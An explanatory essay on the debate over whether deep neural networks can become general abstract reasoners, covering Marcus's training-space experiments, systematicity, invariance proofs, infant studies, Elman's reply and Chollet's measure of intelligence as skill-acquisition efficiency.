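# Why deep neural networks may fail to become general abstract reasoners

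## What the argument claims, and the terms it needs

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns to turn inputs into outputs by adjusting a large number of internal settings until its outputs match a set of examples. Most of the best-known artificial intelligence of the past decade, from image recognition to chatbots, uses such networks. Since the 1980s, critics, many of them psychologists and philosophers, have argued that a network trained this way does well on cases that resemble its examples but badly on other cases. This would limit its ability to reason abstractly, which largely means applying rules to unfamiliar cases.

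The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made an early version of the criticism in 1988, and Steven Pinker and Alan Prince made another that year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist long at New York University, has been its most persistent advocate since then. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he dates his own "training distribution argument" to 1998. The dispute bears on whether deep learning can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual tasks people can.

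### How a network learns

Take a network small enough to work by hand. A shop sells apples and pears, and the network has to learn to total a bill without anyone supplying the prices. It has two inputs, the number of apples and the number of pears, and a weight for each:

output = (apple weight × apples) + (pear weight × pears)

Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 3, and both weights start at 1. The first training example is a bill for two apples and one pear, totaling 7. The network outputs 3, which is 4 too low. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input on that weight. With a step size of 0.1, the apple weight rises by 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8 and the pear weight by 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.4. The weights are now 1.8 and 1.4, and the network outputs 5 for the same bill, so the error has halved. The next bill is for one apple and three pears, totaling 11. The network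 outputs 6, which is 5 too low, and the same rule changes the weights to 2.3 and 2.9. After more bills, the weights settle close to 2 and 3.

This is gradient descent: each correction moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Larger networks add hidden layers, rows of units between input and output, and "deep" just means that there are several of them. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a non-linear function of the sum, which lets the whole network fit curves as well as straight lines. An algorithm called back-propagation works backwards from the error at the output and assigns each weight its share of the blame. The principle stays the same. (So does one small feature of the arithmetic, from which Marcus derives his own version of the argument: if no training bill ever included plums, a plum weight would stay wherever it started.)

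### Training distribution, inductive bias, variable

The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of cases from which a network's training examples come. For the bills in the example, this was perhaps a week of small purchases. An *out-of-distribution test* takes its cases from a different distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) writes the training distribution as P_tr(X,Y) and the test distribution as P_te(X,Y), where X is the input and Y is the right answer. Any difference between the two counts, from a slightly different set of customers to cases of a completely different kind. According to the survey, no model can generalise if the test cases bear no resemblance to the training cases. Nobody in this dispute expects a network to do so, but they disagree about which kinds of resemblance a network can use.

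If the training bills never covered more than five pieces of fruit, a bill for 400 apples is out of distribution. The little network still gets it right, because its designer built it to multiply and add, which is how the shop calculates its bills. If the shop introduced a discount on large orders, the network would get those bills wrong, however many small bills it had trained on. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the textbook example of a model that can only fit straight lines, which will miss the curve y = x² regardless of the amount of data.

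The learner's *inductive bias* helps in one case and hurts in the other. This bias is whatever makes the learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the idea its standard statement in 1980, when he argued that consistency with the examples is never enough to pick out one generalisation (recounted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives an example in which a learner receives the pairs 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 6 and 6, 8 and 8. Asked what goes with 7, nearly everyone will answer 7. But the function "leave even numbers alone and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the four pairs equally well, and it gives 6. Nothing in the data favours either answer, so a learner that answers 7 does so because of its bias.

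The bias in a deep network has many sources. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists the network's building blocks, the order of the training material and the optimisation algorithm, among others. Engineers build in some biases on purpose, while others are unintended by-products. Convolution, a standard design for image networks, is a deliberate bias that makes a network process a circle in the top left of a picture the same way as one in the bottom right.

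A *variable* is a placeholder, such as x in f(x) = x, and a rule written with it applies to any value that fills it. Ordinary computers handle variables easily. For example, the instruction that copies one memory register into another works on any pattern of bits, including patterns the machine has never held before. *Symbol manipulation* is computing entirely by applying explicit rules to variables and structured expressions, as algebra and conventional programs do. A *neurosymbolic system* combines symbol manipulation with neural networks.

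### From the fruit shop to reasoning models

A large language model (LLM) learns by the same kind of correction, but on a different task and a much larger scale. As Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the network receives a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next, which means maximising the sum of log Pr(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i−1}) over the training text. To produce writing, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable parameters, compared with two in the fruit network.

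LLMs use a design called the *transformer*. In an LLM, every position in the text can draw information from earlier positions at each layer, and how much it draws from each depends on the text's content. After learning to predict text, most models are trained further to follow instructions.

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can read back as it goes. A *reasoning model* is an LLM with extra training to produce long chains of thought. This training uses reinforcement learning to reward chains that reach correct answers (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025). Because a reasoning model learns partly from its own attempts at problems, its training distribution is no longer simply a sample of what people have written, and it is harder to say what lies outside that distribution.

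### The argument in steps

Critics have put the case in many ways over the years. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Neural networks generalise to cases that resemble their training data, and tend to fail on cases that do not.
2. Abstract reasoning needs relations that hold whatever fills them.
3. A general reasoner will keep meeting cases unlike its data.
4. More data or more computing power does not change premise 1.
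5. So neural networks, alone, will not become general reasoners.

In Marcus's version of premise 1, networks *interpolate* well but *extrapolate* badly. On this view, they give right answers for new cases among or close to their training examples, but go wrong on cases that differ from those examples in a way training never covered. This allows for some generalisation, and Marcus says explicitly in *Breaking news* that current models are not literally lookup tables.

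Some opponents reply that networks generalise much further than this. Others doubt that the premise has a definite meaning. A writer on the forum LessWrong, in *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, points out that LLMs can combine attributes that never occurred together in any training example. If every such recombination counts as "inside the training distribution", it is hard to say what falls outside it, and a critic can always explain a failure afterwards by saying the case was outside it. This objection is fair, because Premise 1 predicts something only if one can say beforehand which cases are unlike the data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) shows that stricter definitions can place the same prediction either inside or outside the distribution.

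*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) illustrates premise 2 with the invented word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say at once whether they or a friend have a schmister. They need no labelled examples, because the definition applies to any person. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus links this to a distinction philosophers draw between the meaning of "even number" and the list of all even numbers, and in his view networks work from the list.

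Those who dispute this premise follow the connectionists, the psychologists and computer scientists who revived neural networks in the 1980s. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed that children could learn the English past tense without having a rule for it in their heads; the "rule" would be a linguist's description of what the network of connections does. Marcus recalls in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called in 2015 for operations on large vectors (long lists of numbers) to replace the rule-based handling of symbols. If human thought also works this way, a network could reason as well as a person without containing anything that could properly be called a variable.

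Premise 3 is more about the world than about networks. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus calls the unfamiliar cases "outliers". His example comes from a video about driverless car accidents, one of which involved an overturned double trailer. In the video, Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that a driverless car's system has no pictures of overturned trailers to train on, while a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus concludes that a driver needs the general rule *don't run into big things*, since no collection of examples will include every big thing at every angle. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that researchers often expect this sort of generalisation to matter for general-purpose machines.

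One way around premise 3 is to broaden the training data until few cases are unlike it. An LLM trained on much of what people have written will encounter fewer unfamiliar cases than a network trained only on street scenes. People who rely on ever broader training are, in effect, betting against the premise. This approach looks more promising for work that people have documented at length than for situations nobody has written down.

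Premise 4 is where the critics disagree with those who expect scale to be enough. Supporters of scaling can point to a long record of improvement. Xiao and Zhu observe that performance has continued to rise, "somewhat surprisingly", as models and datasets have grown. Marcus answers that better scores leave the underlying problem unsolved, and that AGI needs methods that generalise better beyond their data. But he also wrote in 2018 that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about finite data and computing power, and specifically about how quickly performance on unfamiliar cases improves as the data grow.

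LeCun partly agrees with each side. According to Marcus, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning agree that adding layers and data is not enough, and even that human-like AI will have to manipulate symbols. But they think a network could learn to do this without built-in symbolic machinery. Marcus has never ruled this out, but he thinks current kinds of networks are unlikely to manage it.

This makes the word "alone" in the conclusion ambiguous. For Marcus, any system that uses both neural networks and symbols is a hybrid, however it acquired the symbols. If a network taught itself algebra, LeCun would count it as a success for deep learning, and Marcus would count it as a neurosymbolic system. The ambiguity has already had practical effects. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that the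 model builds symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of how a situation works that it can use to predict what will happen next. Someone on the other side could cite the same behaviour as proof that a trained network can do what Marcus doubted.

### How strong a claim?

People who state the conclusion do not always mean the same thing by it, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

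Hardly anyone in this debate defends the strongest version of the argument, that neural networks cannot reason abstractly *in principle*. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recognised in 1943 that networks of simple model neurons could carry out logic, and Marcus grants that deep networks can represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs. He said explicitly in 1998 that the argument is about learning. It claims that weights that would compute the rule exist, but that training fails to find them.

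The more usual claim is therefore that networks *under present methods of training* will not become general reasoners. This claim has the merit that it could be false, but the meaning of "present methods" has changed over time. In 1998 the phrase meant networks with one hidden layer. In 2018 it meant mostly image classifiers, speech recognisers and game players, and by 2026 it includes reasoning models that write and run their own programs. A critic who makes this claim needs to say which changes would count as extensions of existing methods and which as the new idea the critics were asking for.

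In the mildest version of the argument, networks will reason about unfamiliar cases, but they will fail too often or need too much data and computing. Testing this requires measuring how often they fail and how much data and computing they use, since a single success or failure can't settle it. To conclude that such networks are not general reasoners, one must also assume that a general reasoner has to be reliable. People often are not. Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes on long, tedious puzzles, but replies that AGI ought to combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of a computer. That standard is stricter than doing what people can do, and a system might well match people without meeting it.

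Much of what Marcus wrote in the autumn of 2026 fits this milder version. Marcus says the key question about Astra's world models is how robust the ability is. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to two things that few other fields have: a program, Lean, that checks proofs mechanically, and a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for it.

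## Marcus: networks do not learn rules over variables

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think other things made of the same parts. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they used it to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind.

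They explain this by saying that thoughts have parts. If a mind stores "John loves Mary" as a structure, with John in the lover's slot and Mary in the other, it can form "Mary loves John" by swapping the two. A network may handle both thoughts, or it may have a unit that stands for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that nothing about networks as such favours the kind that handles both, whereas people can always think both.

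*Systematicity redux*, a later paper on this challenge, presents it as a dilemma. Networks are inadequate as a theory of thought if they cannot explain systematicity, but if they explain it by implementing structured symbols, they are no alternative to the older theory that thought consists of such symbols.

That second possibility is a problem only for psychologists who hoped to explain the mind without symbols. An engineer would be glad to find that a trained network had become a symbol manipulator. For AI, the important question is whether training can produce such a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not settle that question, and Marcus took it up ten years later.

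### The even-number experiment

Marcus tested networks on one of the simplest rules, f(x) = x, which copies its input. He explains why he chose it in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Every new input to such a rule has its own new output, so a learner cannot rely on memorised answers.

The network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, and each input unit held one digit of a binary number. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible patterns, it easily learned to copy them. He then trained it on even numbers only. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the rightmost digit was 0 in every input and output. When he tested the network on odd numbers, it copied every digit except the last, so an input of ten ones produced nine ones and a zero. Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers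 and the order of the examples, but the network still did not generalise to odd numbers. When he informally gave adults a five-digit version, they consistently copied the final 1.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, lays out the same pattern for four digits:

| Test input | Usual human answer | Typical network answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (even, not in training) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 (odd) | 0011 | 0010 |
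| 1001 (odd) | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 (odd) | 1111 | 1110 |

Marcus does not say that the network is wrong in any absolute sense. The last output digit is never 1 in the training examples, so predicting another 0 is statistically sound, even though people don't do this.

### Why the last digit stays at 0

In the fruit shop, each weight changed in proportion to the error and to the input on that weight. Back-propagation has the same form in every layer:

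change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit

The last input unit had an activation of 0 on every training example. This makes the product of the three factors 0, so the weights leading out of that unit keep their random starting values.

At the output end the weights do move, but they learn the wrong lesson. The error signal of an output unit is

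(target − output) × output × (1 − output)

Suppose the last output unit initially outputs 0.5 and its target is 0. The error signal is then −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a hidden unit active at 0.8, the weight between them falls by 0.01. Each further example lowers the weight again, because the target is always 0. Eventually the unit outputs a value close to 0 whatever the hidden layer's activity. When the network is then given an odd number, the last input switches on for the first time. Its signal passes through untrained weights into a hidden layer that has learned to keep the last output off.

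The tenth output unit does not benefit from the other nine having learned to copy, because each unit's error signal depends only on that unit's own target and output. Marcus calls the two effects input independence and output independence, and uses *training independence* for the pair.

The output units share a hidden layer and influence one another through it, which slightly weakens this argument. Marcus answers in *Relations between Variables* that even with an ideal hidden layer, each output unit still has to learn for itself what to do with it. The argument also doesn't depend entirely on the multiplication by zero. If the designer codes the digit 0 as −1, the weights do change and the algebra gets messier, but Marcus reports that in practice the network still learns only to give the constant.

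### The training space

Marcus defined the *training space* to identify which cases a network of this kind would get wrong. A new case lies inside this space if each of its input features has a value which that feature took during training, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise. If a network is trained on 101 and 011, for instance, 111 is inside the space, while 110 is outside because the third digit was never 0 during training.

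This definition deals with the complaint that critics can always decide after a test what counted as unfamiliar, because anyone can work out the boundary beforehand for a network with fixed input features. A network can still fail on inputs inside the boundary. Marcus left open how well networks generalise there, since this depends on the function, the number of hidden units and other details.

The boundary is also specific to each task. Marcus first taught a network to copy all ten digits, odd numbers included, so that it had plenty of experience with the last digit. He then taught it to reverse the digits using only even numbers, and it did not extend reversal to odd numbers. A person shown that W X H becomes H X W can immediately reverse S O C without having seen those letters in the exercise.

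Marcus found the same failure with words. He used a simple recurrent network, designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. It reads a sentence one word at a time, keeps a trace of the earlier words and predicts the next one. Each word had its own input and output units. After training the network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", Marcus gave it "a blicket is a". Instead of "blicket", it sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes predicted no word strongly. By the argument above, training on examples with 999 words would not help with the thousandth, because that word has its own weights.

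Another of these simulations shows how a network can be right for the wrong reason. Marcus trained the network on sentences in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan, then tried "John blickets". The network activated both "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70, much as a person might expect either name. When he then trained it further on "John blickets Susan" alone, the activation of "Susan" rose and that of "Mary" fell. A person who hears that John blickets Susan does not become less willing to accept that he might also blicket Mary.

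Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network of 1986 seemed to do better. After learning 100 of 104 facts about two families, it got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. But those four facts were about people already in its training data, and the network needs a new unit to represent a new person. A human told that Cain's sibling is Abel can infer that Abel's sibling is Cain. Marcus argues that the network cannot make this inference because it never learns that "sibling" is symmetric.

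### A proof for pairs of letters

Marcus's derivation covers one family of update rules and a handful of simulations. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) proved a more general result in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*. In their example, a learner sees two-letter words labelled good (AA, GG, LL and MM) or bad (AG, LM, GL and MA). Most people immediately say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z has appeared before.

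Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be a relabelling that turns a Y in second place into a Z, and a Z in second place into a Y, and leaves everything else alone. It turns YY into YZ. Now suppose that two things are true:

1. τ(D) = D. The relabelling leaves the training data as they were. This holds here, since the data contain no Y or Z.
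2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). If one relabels the training data and the test word together, the rating does not change.

Then L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), where the first step uses condition 1 and the second uses condition 2. So the learner gives YZ the same rating as YY and cannot distinguish the identical pair from the non-identical one.

The hard part is showing that real networks meet condition 2. Brugiapaglia and colleagues note that an input affects a network only through the first layer of weights. With one-hot coding, where each letter has 26 input units and exactly one of them is on, the relabelling just swaps two sets of those weights. If the designer draws the starting weights at random, both sets have the same distribution, and gradient descent preserves this symmetry at every step, however many layers the network has. Because the starting weights are random, the result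 applies to the distribution of ratings over many runs. One network may rate YY above YZ, but another is just as likely to do the opposite.

The theorem applies to any learner that meets the two conditions, not just to neural networks. It shows that the data and the method together contain too little information to separate the two words. The theorem does not cover a learner with a built-in test for sameness, because swapping Y and Z only in second place turns a matching pair into a mismatched one, which that learner would detect. Something has to break the symmetry, which could be the learner's design, the encoding or earlier experience. The proof does not establish Marcus's view that it has to be machinery for variables.

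### What infants do

*Relations between Variables* describes a 1999 experiment in which Marcus and three colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants can learn rules over variables. For two minutes, each infant listened to three-syllable "sentences" that followed one pattern, either ABA (ga-ti-ga) or ABB (ga-ti-ti). The experimenters then played sentences made of entirely new syllables, such as wo-fe-wo and wo-fe-fe. Half fitted the pattern the infant had heard and half broke it. The experimenters measured how long the infant looked at a flashing light on the loudspeaker. The infants looked longer when a sentence broke the pattern.

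The infants might have been noticing only whether a syllable came twice in a row, as it does in ABB but not ABA. So another experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and infants could tell these apart too. The experimenters also made sure that the test syllables differed in sound features that had not varied during training, such as voicing (the difference between b and p), so training doesn't help a network that codes syllables by such features. Marcus tried Elman's network on the task, first with one unit per word and then with phonetic features, and it failed both times.

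Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants extract "algebra-like" rules. The psychologists James McClelland and David Plaut replied that same year that the results did not help settle whether infants do so. They agreed with Marcus that what a network learns about one stimulus carries over to another only if both activate some of the same units. But they argued that this overlap need not be present in the raw input, because a network can learn overlapping internal codes for inputs that do not overlap.

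They offered several ways in which this could happen in an infant. The training and test syllables might both have varied in loudness, for example, which nobody had controlled for. The ear might register loudness relative to the neighbouring syllables, so that quite different sounds produce the same pattern of "louder, softer, softer". Or an infant's perceptual system might mark each syllable as the same as the one before it or different. ABB then ends in "different, same" and AAB ends in "same, different", and ordinary statistical learning can distinguish the two.

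This last suggestion brings the two sides fairly close together, because a detector that marks any two matching syllables as "same", including syllables it has never heard, already does much of what Marcus means by an operation over variables. McClelland and Plaut can fairly answer that noticing a repetition is a modest perceptual skill and does not indicate a general capacity for algebra. The experiment is good evidence that infants can compare new syllables, but it does not show whether they are born with this ability or learn it from seven months of listening, or whether it extends to relations other than repetition. The study also did not rule out neural networks in general, and Marcus has said that he and his colleagues never meant it to. By his count, at least nine models of the result appeared in less than a year.

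### Elman's reply

In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman objected that the phrase "outside the training space" has two meanings. It could refer to a familiar item in an unfamiliar role, such as a noun that appeared only as a subject in training and now appears as an object, or to an input with a perceptual feature that the network has never encountered. Marcus means inputs with new features. Elman was not troubled by failures on them and even thought them appropriate, because animals fail in the same way. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes, for example, do not develop the brain cells that respond to them, and adult speakers of Japanese have trouble hearing the difference between r and l. Elman added that infants come to an experiment with a great deal of perceptual experience, while a network usually has only what the experimenter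 gives it.

He found the new-role case more interesting and tested it by training a network on 1,000 sentences from a small artificial language in which the word "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network barely predicted "boy" after "the girl talks to", but after 10,000 steps it did. "Boy" had appeared in the same places as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob" often enough for the network to give it a similar internal code, so the network came to treat it like those words.

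Marcus answered in *Relations between Variables* that this is an easier kind of generalisation, inside the training space. Any word for a person can complete "the girl talks to", so the network only needs to put "boy" in the right class. But only "blicket" correctly completes "a blicket is a", and knowing the word's class does not help the network find it.

Elman is right that a network with an input unit that is never switched on resembles a cat that has never seen a horizontal stripe. His analogy fits the original even-number experiment well but fits the reversal experiment badly, because there the last digit had been switched on many times and the network had copied it correctly. The network could not apply a new operation to that familiar digit, although people do this easily. But one earlier task is very little experience compared with a child's, and Marcus's simulations do not show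 what a network would do after learning thousands of tasks that share their operations.

### How encoding and shared weights change the outcome

All of this depends heavily on how the designer encodes the input. If a single input unit represents the whole number, with an activation of 7 for seven and 400 for four hundred, then a single connection with a weight of 1 will copy any number. This is why the fruit network priced 400 apples correctly. Marcus accepts the example but argues that such a network implements symbol manipulation, because a unit whose activation can be any value is a variable and the connection is a copy instruction. The network is also very limited, since it can learn rules of the form f(x) = mx + b but could never learn to look up a telephone number.

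Most networks use a *distributed* encoding, in which each item switches on several units that it shares with other items, so training may already have used every unit that a new item switches on. Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested this on the letter task. They trained networks with one to three hidden layers on the matching pairs from AA to XX and on 48 mismatched pairs, and ran each version 40 times. With one-hot coding, the ratings for new pairs of Y and Z showed no pattern. When each letter switched on three of 26 units at random, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, but were far from reliable. Brugiapaglia and colleagues let readers decide whether this is an exception to Marcus's claim.

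They also ran the task on pictures of handwritten digits. One network turned each picture into ten numbers, the probabilities that it showed a 0, a 1 and so on. A second network used these numbers to predict whether two pictures showed the same digit. They trained it on the digits 0 to 7 and tested it on 8 and 9. Oddly, the second network did better when the first was badly trained. A good classifier gives almost all the probability to one digit, which is close to one-hot coding, whereas a poor one spreads it over several digits, so the codes for different digits overlap.

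Marcus has two objections to distributed encoding as a general solution. First, some new items will always contain a feature that was absent from training. Second, overlapping codes are ambiguous when a network has to give several answers at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. The answer "Arthur and Victoria" turns on all four units, and so does "Penny and Mike".

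Another remedy is to share weights across positions. Critics of Marcus's drafts suggested a network with one input and one output that moves along the string and handles one digit at a time. It applies what it learns from the first nine digits to the tenth, which solves the even-number problem. Marcus replied that this is just the program "for each digit, copy it", with a small network doing the copying. Convolution shares weights across an image in the same way, and in 2018 he conceded that it guarantees a solution to one class of problems similar to his own.

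However, only some kinds of weight sharing help. A recurrent network uses the same weights for the first and second letters of a word, but Brugiapaglia and colleagues proved that it still can't tell YY from YZ under one-hot coding. The weights for Y and Z get no training in either position, so sharing them between positions doesn't help.

These qualifications matter for LLMs. An LLM gives each token its own starting weights, much as Elman's network did for each word. But some tokens are fragments of words, so an LLM processes a made-up word like "blicket" as pieces that appeared many times in its training data, and the 1998 derivation does not directly apply. Transformers also combine information differently from the networks that Marcus tested, and Brugiapaglia and colleagues left open how transformers would perform on the letter task.

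The reply that a successful network merely implements symbols raises Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma again. Marcus's criterion for implementation is that the network must make the same predictions as some reasonable symbolic program and pass through corresponding intermediate states. The reply is reasonable as a point about psychology, but it concedes a lot as a forecast about AI, since it allows a network to succeed if it contains the right structure. Marcus can still claim that back-propagation will not produce that structure unless somebody builds it in.

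### From one digit to a programme for AI

Twenty years later, Marcus applied the argument to deep learning in general. His 2018 essay lists ten concerns. Some are practical, such as the difficulty of seeing why a network gave a particular answer. The concerns most relevant to abstraction are about definitions, transfer and structure.

Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition, as people can with the made-up word "schmister", and that what it learned transferred poorly. Researchers at Vicarious found that a more efficient successor to DeepMind's game-playing system failed at Breakout when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. A widely circulated video had credited DeepMind's system with realising that the best way to win is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus took the failures to mean that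 such systems have no concept of a wall and learn only responses suited to particular screens.

Marcus's concern about structure goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In the sentence "The teenager who once crossed the Atlantic has now set a flying record," the clause about the Atlantic is embedded in the main clause about the record. Language networks at the time mostly processed a sentence as a plain sequence of words and relied on substitutes for its structure, such as a word's position.

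Marcus argued that many of these problems extend the one he had found with even numbers. This is plausible, but it rests on an analogy. The update rule explains why a network learns nothing from a digit that never changes, but not why a game-playing system fails when the paddle is moved higher. That failure might have a different cause and solution.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposes combining deep learning with the machinery of ordinary software, which consists of variables, instances, bindings that tie an instance to a variable, and operations that work for every instance. He argues that only this machinery is known to handle reliably the kind of knowledge he thinks a dependable system needs. For example, if you break a bottle that contains a liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape, and this holds for bottles of any size and for drinks you have never tasted. The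 machinery learns nothing by itself, whereas deep learning is good at learning from large amounts of data. His proposal also includes a large store of partly abstract and causal knowledge, tools for reasoning with it, and internal models of situations that the system keeps up to date.

Marcus could point to hybrids that already worked. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves, and it played worse without the search. Google's search engine combined neural networks with a symbolic database of facts, though he knew of no public account of how much each contributed. His evidence against relying on networks alone has held up less well. Much of it came from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given a story in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-2 continued it by putting the total at seventeen. Today's models can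 easily do such sums. The case for hybrids can be made without this example, but only if networks remain unreliable with this sort of abstract knowledge.

In his 2025 interview with Hoffmann, Marcus recalled the even-number experiment and said that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function." His network approximated f(x) = x very well on even numbers but had not learned it. It is less obvious what more learning would require. Marcus noted in 1998 that no finite machine computes identity for every number, and that a program limited to numbers up to 2⁶⁴ cannot copy the next one. So learning the function can't require being right about infinitely many cases. It could mean being right throughout the range that the machine can represent, including parts not covered in training, which one can test with new cases. Or it could mean having an operation over variables somewhere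 inside the network, which one can check only by examining the network's internals.

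## Chollet: skill at known tasks is not the ability to learn new ones

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that we can infer little about a system's intelligence from a high score on a task until we know how much data and built-in knowledge went into achieving it.

Chollet's main example is chess. In the 1970s the psychologist Allen Newell expected that a program would need planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because human players use all of these. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and it could only play chess. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but we can't infer the same about a program, because its engineers may have built in what it would otherwise have had to learn.

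Data can replace the engineers' knowledge. Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game with the right action for each, and in a new situation takes the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it will play superbly. But storing more situations does not improve its ability to generalise, which depends only on how it measures similarity. His real-life example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

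### Measuring what the skill cost

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To score a system over a range of tasks, he averages this quantity:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

If the system reaches the required skill in only some of its possible training runs, its score drops accordingly. The last three terms depend on the lengths of computer programs. S is the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

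- *Priors* are the fraction of S that the system's starting state already supplies.
- *Experience* is the useful new information that the system receives in training, also as a fraction of S. A repeated lesson counts again if the system failed to absorb it the first time.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of S still missing for someone who has the system's starting state and the shortest program that gets every training example right.

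Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both points. But the next point, −0.1, is also "true". The short rule gets this wrong, while a longer program that stores the old points and copies the answer of the nearest one gets it right. The difficulty would be zero if the shortest rule that fits the training examples always worked on new cases.

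Suppose two systems go through the same lessons and reach the same skill on a task. For both, the difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.2. The first system learns everything at once and has an experience of 0.3, so the last part of the formula gives 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. The second needs many repetitions and has an experience of 0.8, which gives 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. By this measure, the first system is twice as intelligent on this task. A system that could already do the task before training would score close to zero, however well it performed, because it had nothing left to work out.

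Nobody can calculate such a score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that performs a given task. Chollet meant the formula as a guide for designing tests and did not claim it was the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word.

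The more important point for forecasts about AI is that efficiency matters only where data are scarce. A company that wants a program to do its accounts may not care how many examples the training took. Chollet agrees that adding data is a fair strategy when skill at a known task is the whole aim. But he argues that it fails when a system has to handle tasks its developers did not foresee, which is premise 3 of the critics' argument.

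### How far a system can generalise

Chollet distinguishes three levels of generalisation, according to how unfamiliar the new cases are:

| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | New cases from a known distribution that the training examples cover densely | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Situations nobody foresaw, within one wide field of activity | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
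| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings, and possibly other intelligent animals |

In 2019 Chollet placed deep learning at the level of local generalization. He also argued that a fair test must be new to both the system and its developers. If an engineer studies an IQ test and writes a program to solve it, the program may never have seen the test questions, but the engineer has already worked out how to solve them.

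People's capacity for extreme generalisation has limits. They are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but very poor at finding the longest one, and they can hardly manage puzzles in four dimensions. Chollet concludes that building a machine that can learn any task is not a sensible goal, and that "general" should mean able to learn the range of tasks that people can.

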